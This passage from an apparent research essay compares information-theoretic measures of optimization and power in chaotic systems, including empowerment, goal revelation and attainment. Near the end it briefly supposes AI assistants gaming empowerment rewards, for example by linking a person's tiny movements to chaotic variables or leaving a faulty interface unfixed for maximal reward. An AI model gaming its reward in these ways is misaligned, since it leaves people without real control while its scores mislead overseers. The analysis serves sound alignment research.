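The doubling map can't be reversed, because each position has two predecessors, but the laws of classical mechanics can. *Temporal Entropy Evolution in Stochastic and Delayed Dynamics* (2023) gives a theorem that under any invertible dynamics with a stationary distribution, the divergence from that distribution stays constant. The formula for the loss accordingly gives zero, since a state with only one possible predecessor leaves no uncertainty about the previous state.

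The baker's map is a simple chaotic example, since its vertical coordinate y keeps every digit that the horizontal coordinate x drops. Suppose an agent again puts x in an interval of width 2⁻¹⁰ and y can be anywhere, so the favoured region is a thin vertical strip. After ten steps, the map has stretched and squeezed it into one horizontal strip of the same area. After 20 steps there are 1,024 strips, each 2⁻²⁰ high, and after 30 steps there are about a million, each 2⁻³⁰ high. Their total area never changes, so the exact divergence stays at 10 bits.

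An observer who reads ten digits of each coordinate sees all 10 bits of divergence for the first ten steps. The visible divergence then falls by one bit per step and reaches zero at step 20, when every cell of the observer's grid contains an equal share of the favoured region. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021) gives the timing for a starting patch of size δ and a resolution of ε. With stretching by a factor of 2, the entropy at that resolution can start to rise after log₂(1/ε) − log₂(1/δ) steps and reaches its maximum after log₂(1/ε) + log₂(1/δ) steps. For a square patch with sides of 1/32 and an observer who reads ten digits, this gives steps 5 and 15. The times are the same if the map runs backwards from the patch.

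Physicists have long distinguished the two kinds of entropy. *The Universal Arrow of Time I* (2010) contrasts the entropy of the exact distribution with an entropy calculated over small squares. The entropy of the exact distribution stays constant because regions change shape but keep their area. According to *Trajectory versus probability density entropy*, the exact distribution breaks into ever finer fragments at a rate that depends on both the squeezing and the stretching.

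Neither version of the divergence is a satisfactory score for steering. The exact version permanently credits the agent with a pattern that no real observer could detect. The blurred version is more useful, but it can rise as well as fall. If someone reverses the motion at step 20, the original strip comes back, and the observer sees 10 bits of optimization appear with no apparent source. *Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (2025) notes that blurring the exact distribution generally leads to paradoxical predictions when motion is reversed. Using the divergence to score steering therefore requires specifying a resolution, or a target whose probability the agent is supposed to raise.

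### Conserved quantities and the Telephone Theorem

Conserved quantities, such as the energy of an isolated gas, don't have this problem, because chaos does not spread them into ever finer detail. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* concerns the information that survives a very long chain of steps, like a message whispered down a line in the game of Telephone. The mutual information between the first message and the n-th never increases and cannot be negative, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, each step passes on almost all the information that is left.

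Wentworth proves that information can pass perfectly from one message to the next only through a *deterministic constraint*, which is a pair of functions f and g with

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

In the game, if every player keeps the message the same length, both functions might be that length. Any information that no such constraint carries disappears in the long run.

Wentworth's physical example is a box of gas. Collisions between molecules quickly amplify quantum uncertainty, so the only lasting information is about conserved quantities, such as the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. Nudging a single molecule soon changes the paths of all the others, but no later measurement could reveal the nudge. The effect of warming the gas, however, remains measurable as long as the box stays sealed and insulated.

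Adding a second number that never changes to the doubling map gives a simple version of this contrast. An agent that sets the first ten binary digits of both numbers applies 20 bits. After ten steps, only the 10 bits in the second number remain, and they last indefinitely. A weak push to a chaotic variable can have large effects, but the agent's choice soon becomes hidden. A conserved variable preserves the choice without amplifying it.

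Chaos alone does not destroy information in a reversible system. Each state of the baker's map determines the next one and the previous one, so the whole state counts as a deterministic constraint and, under the theorem, all the information can survive. The gas loses information only if there is noise or precision is limited. Wentworth's later post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* relies on limited precision. As in the exclusive-or examples, an early measurement still carries a lot of information about the later state, but mostly about how that state's leading digits relate to digits too fine to read.

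The post compares this with a randomly chosen function that has a million yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Someone who knows the function and all but 50 of its inputs typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output. So predicting a sensitive quantity requires nearly all of the relevant digits, because knowing only most of them gives almost no information about it.

Redundant copies can preserve information even when every step is noisy. Suppose someone cuts two strings to match the length of a first one, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of typical size σ in every cut. The average length changes less with each generation because more errors cancel. The variances of these changes are σ²/2, σ²/4, σ²/8 and so on, which add up to σ². The average therefore still gives the original length to within about σ, however many generations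 pass.

One commenter calls the mathematics "pretty tautological", because it shows only that uncertainty about the initial state must eventually stop growing and gives no way to find the quantities that last. The theorem also gives no timescale. For the doubling map, the Lyapunov exponent provides one, since ten binary digits of the initial state last ten steps.

### Optimization as the compression of disturbances

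Another series of posts on LessWrong measures optimization without a reference distribution. It compares the growth of a small disturbance with and without the agent's response. Suppose someone slightly changes an early quantity sₙ and records the effect on a later quantity sₘ. They do this once with the agent A free to respond, and once with A frozen, so that it behaves exactly as it would have done without the disturbance. The measure is

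Op = −log₂ | (∂sₘ/∂sₙ with A responding) / (∂sₘ/∂sₙ with A frozen) |

The posts use natural logarithms. Op is positive if the agent's response shrinks the disturbance and negative if the response enlarges it. Liang also freezes part of the system but compares entropies.

The derivatives in this formula are the products of slopes that define the Lyapunov exponent. Over a long period, Op per step is therefore the Lyapunov exponent with the agent frozen minus the exponent with the agent responding, so an agent optimizes in this sense when its responses lower the exponent.

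In the linear model of the doubling map near 0, a disturbance doubles at each step if the agent's actions are frozen. A controller that sets its action to −1.5 times the displacement halves the disturbance instead, so it scores 2 bits per step. An agent whose action equals the displacement pushes the system further away, which triples the disturbance and scores −0.58 bits. The random kicker scores zero because its kicks don't depend on the state, and the perfect stabilizer's score is infinite because it cancels the disturbance completely. Transfer entropy ranked these two agents in the opposite order. A controller has to score more than one bit per step for disturbances to shrink, which is also the threshold in the data-rate theorem.

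One post applies the measure to Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, treating one variable as the agent. At a chaotic setting, Op fluctuated wildly but in most cases tended to become negative, since the variables' responses to one another drive trajectories apart. Op was also negative for some pairs of variables at a setting where the whole system settles to a single point, so a system can converge without its parts optimizing one another.

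Op can miss strong control because it considers only tiny disturbances. When a room is much too cold, a thermostat with limited power is already heating at full strength. Making the room slightly colder does not change its behaviour, so its Op is zero. The post corrects for this by adding up the compression over a range of starting temperatures. For a thermostat set to 25 degrees that can change the temperature by 1 degree per unit of time, the total over ten units of time is 19.96. The thermostat can reach its setting in that time from anywhere between 15 and 35 degrees, so the total nearly equals the 20-degree width of that range, and it halves if the thermostat's power is halved.

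Op does not depend on where the system ends up. A controller that holds the doubling map near the wrong point scores as highly as one that holds it near the right one.

### Bombs and saboteurs

A bomb reliably changes a great deal, but the debris can end up in many different arrangements. Alex Flint raised this case in the discussion of *clarifying the agent like structure problem*, where Wentworth asks whether any system that robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states must contain a world model and a search process. Flint suggested that a nuclear bomb steers many distant objects very robustly, but perhaps not into a small set of states, because the result has high entropy. One commenter replied that high entropy means a large part of the state space. Another called the bomb's method brute force and proposed counting only actions that are specific to the starting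 situation.

The divergence can fail to exclude such cases. On the doubling map, the counterpart of a bomb is a saboteur who disables a controller. Suppose the controller keeps the system in a window 2⁻¹⁹ wide near 0, but fails in one trial in 1,024, leaving the system anywhere. The saboteur makes it fail every time. Against a uniform reference, the controller has applied about 19 bits and the saboteur none. If the reference is instead what would have happened without the saboteur, the saboteur has applied 10 bits, as many as the steering agent applies by hitting a chosen cell. The change in entropy distinguishes the two cases, because the sabotage raises entropy by about 19 bits and hitting the cell lowers it by 10.

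The compression measure, Op, is also zero for the bomb. The bomb would explode in the same way if a parked car had stood a metre further along the street, so freezing its behaviour does not change how that disturbance develops. This result matches the proposal to count only actions that are specific to the situation.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. A bomb meets every condition except possibly the small target, because the size of the target depends on the resolution of the description, as with the baker's map. Rubble can be arranged in far more ways than an intact city, but all those arrangements count as one state if we record only whether any building is left standing.

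*Defining optimization*, a wiki page, adds the example of a bottle cap. The cap greatly reduces the number of places where the water could end up, so it would have a large divergence from an open bottle, but few people would call it an optimizer. The page also notes that optimization may be only temporary in an ergodic system, where trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space. On the doubling map, it lasts only while an agent keeps acting. To maintain its 19 bits, the controller near 0 has to replace the one bit that the map removes at every step.

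## Can an influence score stand in for power?

Holding a chaotic system near a chosen point is a small example of power, in the everyday sense of being able to get what one wants. Empowerment does not refer to what anyone wants, but it was proposed as a general measure of an agent's control over its world, and there is a strong case for it.

### The case for empowerment

Empowerment includes power that an agent has but doesn't use, like that of a general who commands an army but gives no orders. Transfer entropy would not capture this unused power. Klyubin and colleagues compare calculating empowerment to removing an agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, which is the agent's body and its connection to the world.

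They also argue that a measure of power should not assume a goal, because goals change. Someone might want a balanced pole to fall to the right, and an agent that maximizes empowerment would work against this. But an agent can easily let an upright pole fall to the right, whereas it cannot raise a fallen one. High empowerment therefore puts an agent in a good position when a new goal comes up. Pursuing a goal can lower empowerment for a while, as when a predator spends energy on a chase, but over a long enough horizon a successful hunt raises it again.

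Empowerment leaves out goals, so it avoids two faults of POWER, a rival measure proposed by Alexander Turner and colleagues. POWER is the best reward an agent could expect to obtain, averaged over many possible reward functions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objects that the result depends on how likely the analyst takes each reward function to be. POWER is also high in a state where rewards arrive whatever the agent does. Oberman credits empowerment with measuring "steering, not luck", but uses the phrase to mean only the ability to change outcomes, which an agent that kicks the doubling map at random also has.

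Sensitivity to small actions can also be an advantage. Tiomkin and colleagues point out that an agent with unlimited force could push any controllable system anywhere. A weak agent needs places where small actions have large effects, which give it many possible futures. In their pendulum experiment, the map of empowerment over all states resembled the one engineers derive from a reward for reaching the top, although nobody had specified such a reward. An agent whose actions made no difference could reach its goals only by luck, so some influence is necessary for power.

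### Influence that serves no goal

Influence alone does not amount to power, because much of it may be useless. The 2005 paper by Klyubin and colleagues that introduced empowerment describes a hypothetical agent that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Evolution towards higher empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash were useless.

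Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Jobst Heitzig develop this objection into a set of theorems in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They observe that human goals are few and coarse compared with the possible states of the world. For example, people care whether a room is clean but not where each dust particle lies, while empowerment counts every distinguishable arrangement of the dust.

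In this setting, a human pursues one of N goals for a fixed number of steps, while a robot affects which of the human's actions work. All goals are equally likely, and no course of events satisfies more than one. An observer sees every state but doesn't know the goal. Four quantities describe the situation.

*Attainment*, C(g), is the probability that the human would reach goal g if the human pursued it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine the attainments of all the goals into a score that they call *individual power*:

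I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ, summed over the goals

The exponent ζ is at least 1, and larger values give more weight to goals the human can reach reliably. A human who can reach any of k goals with certainty, and no others, has log₂ k bits of power.

*Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the goal G and the trajectory ξ, the full sequence of states. It measures how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching the states.

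*Directed information*, Massey's count of what the actions add to the prediction of each new state, is

I(A→ξ) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀,…,Sₜ₋₁), summed over the steps t

According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), directed information from actions to states equals ordinary mutual information when information flows only in that direction. If the human also reacts to the states, mutual information includes the flow from states to actions as well, which directed information leaves out.

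*Empowerment*, E, is here the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce.

### The chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that these quantities always come in the same order:

B ≤ I(G;ξ) ≤ I(A→ξ) ≤ E

The floor B depends only on individual power and the number of goals:

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I/N

Here h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. B is zero if power is so low that e exceeds (N − 1)/N, the error rate of random guessing.

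To see why goal revelation is at least B, suppose the observer guesses whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This guess is right whenever the human succeeds, so its error rate is at most e. To remove the observer's remaining doubt, someone would have to say whether the guess was right, which takes at most h(e) bits, and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 goals was correct. This argument is known as Fano's inequality. With four goals, ζ = 1 and an average attainment of 75 per cent, at most 1.21 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty can remain, so the trajectory reveals at least 0.79 bits.

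The next inequality holds because the goal can affect the world only through the human's actions. The usual theorem that processing cannot add information does not apply directly, because the human may react to earlier states. Suppose that the states are pure noise and the human's only action is to report whether the first state matched the goal. The states alone reveal nothing about the goal, but someone who also sees the report can learn something about the goal from them. Directed information deals with this correctly, and gives an exact relation:

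I(A→ξ) = I(G;ξ) + I(A→ξ | G)

The last term is the influence that comes from randomness in the human's actions once the goal is fixed. It can't be negative, so revelation never exceeds directed information.

Directed information in turn cannot exceed empowerment, because the human's actual way of acting is one of those over which empowerment takes the maximum.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. The paper does not discuss chaos, but adapting its chain of inequalities to the doubling map gives a counterexample to each reversal. The goals are the 1,024 cells the system could be in at step 20. Everyone knows x₀, the agent kicks once at time 0, and the ten-digit reading at step 20 counts as the trajectory. All columns except attainment are in bits.

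| Agent | Average attainment | Floor B | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Steering, but always one cell off | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Random | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Idle | 1/1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that always lands one cell to the right of its target never succeeds, but an observer who knows about the error can infer its goal from the outcome. The random agent's kick determines the outcome but doesn't depend on its goal. Empowerment is the only column in which all four agents have the same score.

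The steering agent's directed information equals its goal revelation because the goal completely determines its kick. The same is true of any agent that follows a fixed rule for each goal, for the same reason that the perfect stabilizer's transfer entropy was zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal and maximizing directed information are opposite activities, since rational pursuit tends towards fixed rules while maximizing directed information requires randomness.

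The chain implies that an agent with very little empowerment cannot have much power. For example, an agent with one bit of empowerment could reach 1,024 goals of this kind no more than about 16 per cent of the time on average. High empowerment, however, does not guarantee much power.

### The toggle board

An assistant that chose the environment with the most empowerment could leave a person unable to reach any goal. In an example from the same paper, a human stands in a hub that has a board of seven switches and opens onto four rooms. The human wants to be in one particular room and has three steps to get there. A robot decides whether the doors or the switches work.

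If the switches work, then at each step the human can flip any one of them or do nothing. That makes eight distinguishable results per step, so the human's empowerment over three steps is 3 × log₂ 8, or 9 bits. But the doors are blocked, so the human can't reach any of the rooms.

If the doors work, the human can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hub throughout. These 13 possible histories give an empowerment of log₂ 13, or 3.70 bits. The human now reaches the chosen room every time, and the trajectory reveals all 2 bits of the goal. The other 1.70 bits come from options such as waiting before going in, which a human with a goal doesn't need.

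The switches therefore score 5.30 bits higher on empowerment, and adding more switches or steps can widen the gap without limit. The human could use the switches to signal which room they want, revealing up to 2 bits, but they would still be in the hub.

Chaotic variables can replace the switches, although this adaptation is not in the paper. Suppose the human acts only once, at time 0. With the doors blocked, the human can give each of seven separate doubling maps a kick of up to 2⁻²⁰. Twenty steps later, an observer who knows all the starting points reads ten digits of each position. With the doors open, the human either enters a room or stays in the hub.

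| What works | Empowerment in bits | Goal revelation in bits | Attainment of each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven switches, three steps | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors, three steps | 3.70 | 2 | 1 |
| Seven chaotic variables, one kick each | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Doors, one choice | 2.32 | 2 | 1 |

The butterfly is in this position. A movement too small to notice scores 70 bits, about 30 times as much as a free choice of rooms. The chaotic variables are in one way worse than the switches, because a person can set a switch deliberately but would have to know the starting point to about 30 binary digits to choose where a kick leads. Nobody has to build these variables either, since the air in the hub already contains plenty of them. In practice, random disturbances would remove most of the 70 bits, but an analyst who assumed that everything else stayed fixed would still report the full score.

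### The scrambled interface

Goal revelation would give the right result for the toggle board, because it is zero when the doors are blocked, but it fails in a different way. Suppose a human has two possible goals and an interface that delivers the intended one 90 per cent of the time, and its failures give no clue to the goal. An observer learns the goal whenever the interface succeeds, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits, while the floor B is 0.531 bits.

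Now someone swaps the two outputs, and the human keeps using the interface as before. An observer who knows about the swap can still identify the goal 90 per cent of the time, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. But the human always gets either the wrong outcome or a failure, so attainment falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals, and the floor falls to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the same happens with any number of goals. Mutual information doesn't depend on which label belongs to which outcome, so no function of goal revelation can guarantee any attainment. In real life a person would probably notice the swap and press the other button, so attainment would stay at zero only until they adapted. The theorem is still a serious objection to using revelation as a reward, because an assistant could get the maximum reward without correcting the fault.

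### How often do the scores agree?

The toggle board and the scrambled interface are deliberately extreme. To examine ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the human had eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a goal. The probabilities linking actions to outcomes were random, and the human always took the action most likely to produce the desired outcome. Each trial lasted one step.

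The four quantities came in the predicted order in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. Five equally likely goals have 2.32 bits of uncertainty, so most of it remained after the outcome was known. Noise accounted for 1.69 bits of the remainder, and another 0.14 bits remained because the same action was sometimes best for two different goals.

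The researchers then ranked the states in each environment by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Scores compared | Kendall's τ | Same state ranked highest |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | – |

A τ of 0.58 means that empowerment and the floor put about 79 per cent of pairs of states in the same order. The top state was also the same about half the time, compared with 2 per cent by chance with 50 states. When the top states differed, they were usually close in rank. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. Agreement fell as the environments grew. The τ between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, but 0.70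 with eight goals and twelve actions.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their simulation favours agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so no influence was useless, and no interface was scrambled. Adding useless influence or a scrambled interface could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Chaos also couldn't affect the results, because small differences can't grow much in a single step. The results are therefore weak evidence that empowerment would be a good substitute for attainment in a chaotic system.

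### What attainment requires

Heitzig and Potham calculate attainment by working backwards from the end. It is 1 in any state where the goal holds. In any other state that is not final, it is

C(s) = γ · (average of C over the possible next states)

The factor γ is slightly below 1, so later success counts a little less. The average depends on how the human would act when pursuing that goal and how everyone else would act.

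They derive the formula for individual power from a list of requirements. For example, adding a goal that the human can't reach must not change the score, and the scores of two unconnected situations must add up. They also require that a choice between two certain outcomes is worth more than a choice between two coin tosses, which makes ζ greater than 1. They recommend ζ = 2. With this value, a human who can bring about any of k possible outcomes scores log₂ k bits, and a human who faces k equally likely outcomes whatever the human does scores −log₂ k bits. They interpret the second case as nature having all the power.

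The drawback of this measure is that someone has to decide which goals count. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice can distort the score, for instance if one goal is listed in many slightly different versions. The choice also leaves the score open to manipulation. They suggest avoiding it by making every possible state a goal. But then every arrangement of the switches and every position of a chaotic variable is also a goal, and the measure loses its main advantage over empowerment. They prove that in a one-step world where every outcome is a goal, a perfectly rational human's individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as the human's empowerment.

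The measure also requires a model of how skilled the human is. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which presents an earlier version of the measure, lists reasons why people fall short of the best they could attain, including limited information, imperfect execution and limited thinking power. The 2026 paper suggests modelling behaviour as a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning, with a number β for how reliably a person picks the best option.

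The skill model can change the result substantially. Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, only one of which achieves the goal. In this model, the person picks it with probability

C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

More options let a person reach more goals but also lead to more mistakes. Individual power is highest when the number of options, k, is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has 19 options and gives the person 2.4 bits of power. With 1,024 options, the person's empowerment is 10 bits, but their power is −1.4 bits.

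### How far does this solve the chaos problem?

Chaos inflates an influence score in two ways. The agent may influence details that don't matter to anyone, or it may influence something that matters without being able to choose the result. A suitable list of goals removes the useless details from the score. If no goal concerns the positions of the hub's seven chaotic variables, the 70 bits no longer count.

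But people do care whether there is a tornado, so the list of goals can't explain why a butterfly has no power over tornadoes. The butterfly's lack of power depends on the model of skill. The table shows Heitzig and Potham's formula applied to an agent whose goals are the 1,024 cells at step 20 of the doubling map. The agent aims as well as its knowledge of x₀ allows.

| What the agent knows about x₀ | Chance of hitting a chosen cell | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment if the analyst assumes x₀ is known |
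|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value to within 2⁻²⁵ | 1/32 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Nothing | 1/1,024 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

With the recommended ζ, an agent that knows nothing about x₀ scores −10 bits, while a perfectly informed agent scores +10. The negative score is reasonable for the butterfly, but the formula gives it only if the analyst models the agent's ignorance correctly. The chain of bounds assumes that the human, the robot and the observer can all see the exact state. Under that assumption, an analyst who also treated the butterfly as a perfect planner would credit it with 10 bits of power.

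Empowerment calculated from what the agent itself knows also fixes this part of the problem, since it falls to 5 bits and then to zero, the same values as in the ζ = 1 column. Attainment adds the ability to use coarse goals. If people care only whether the system ends up in the left or the right half of the interval, an agent that knows x₀ to within 2⁻²⁵ can bring about either outcome with certainty. Its power is then exactly 1 bit, however finely an observer could measure the result.

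Unlike empowerment, attainment also gives an agent credit for luck. If a list contains overlapping goals that would come true anyway, such as "no tornado today" and "no tornado before noon", a butterfly attains both on most days. With k goals that are certain to come true, the formula gives the butterfly log₂ k bits of power even if it does nothing.

A second floor in the paper by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offers a way to correct for luck. They designed it for goals that overlap, and it compares the success rate P with the rate q at which a trajectory would satisfy a randomly chosen goal:

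goal revelation ≥ P · log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) · log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − q)]

This comparison is close to the definition of steering. The steering agent has P = 1 and q = 1/1,024, which gives 10 bits. The random agent scores zero because P = q, as does a butterfly whose goals would all come true whatever it did. The sign of P − q needs a separate check, because an agent that misses its goals more often than chance also gets a positive score.

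Researchers can estimate both rates from records of real behaviour, as long as the records show which goal the person was pursuing. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using the result to monitor how much control the users of an AI system still have. They advise against using it as a reward, since a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt it.

### Assistants and threats

Several research groups have built AI assistants that try to increase a human's empowerment. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the variety of final states the human could reach, and Vivek Myers and colleagues rewarded one for how much the human's actions influenced later states. The toggle-board result applies to such assistants wherever people can control more features of the world than they have goals about. It proves that this kind of reward can go wrong,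 but not that it did in these assistants.

Chaos would make the fault easy to exploit. If the score treated a chaotic system's state as known, an assistant could score very high by connecting a person's slightest movements to that system. An assistant that maximized attainment would gain nothing from this, given sensible goals and a realistic model of the person. But it might try to influence which goals were on the list. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of the three measures is a safe objective by itself.

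Influence may be closer to the right quantity for assessing a threat. Oberman uses different measures for a person and for an AI that advises them. The person's power is what they can still guarantee by their own choices, whatever the AI says. Oberman rejects empowerment for this purpose because a loss of empowerment doesn't show what the person can still attain. The AI's power is how far its advice could move events from the course they would otherwise have taken. This measure counts the ability to wreck a plan as much as the ability to help with it, which Oberman considers correct for a measure of threat. An agent that can only kick at random can't bring about an outcome of its choice, but if its kicks are strong enough, it can still knock a controlled system off course, and that may be all that matters to the people who depend on that system.
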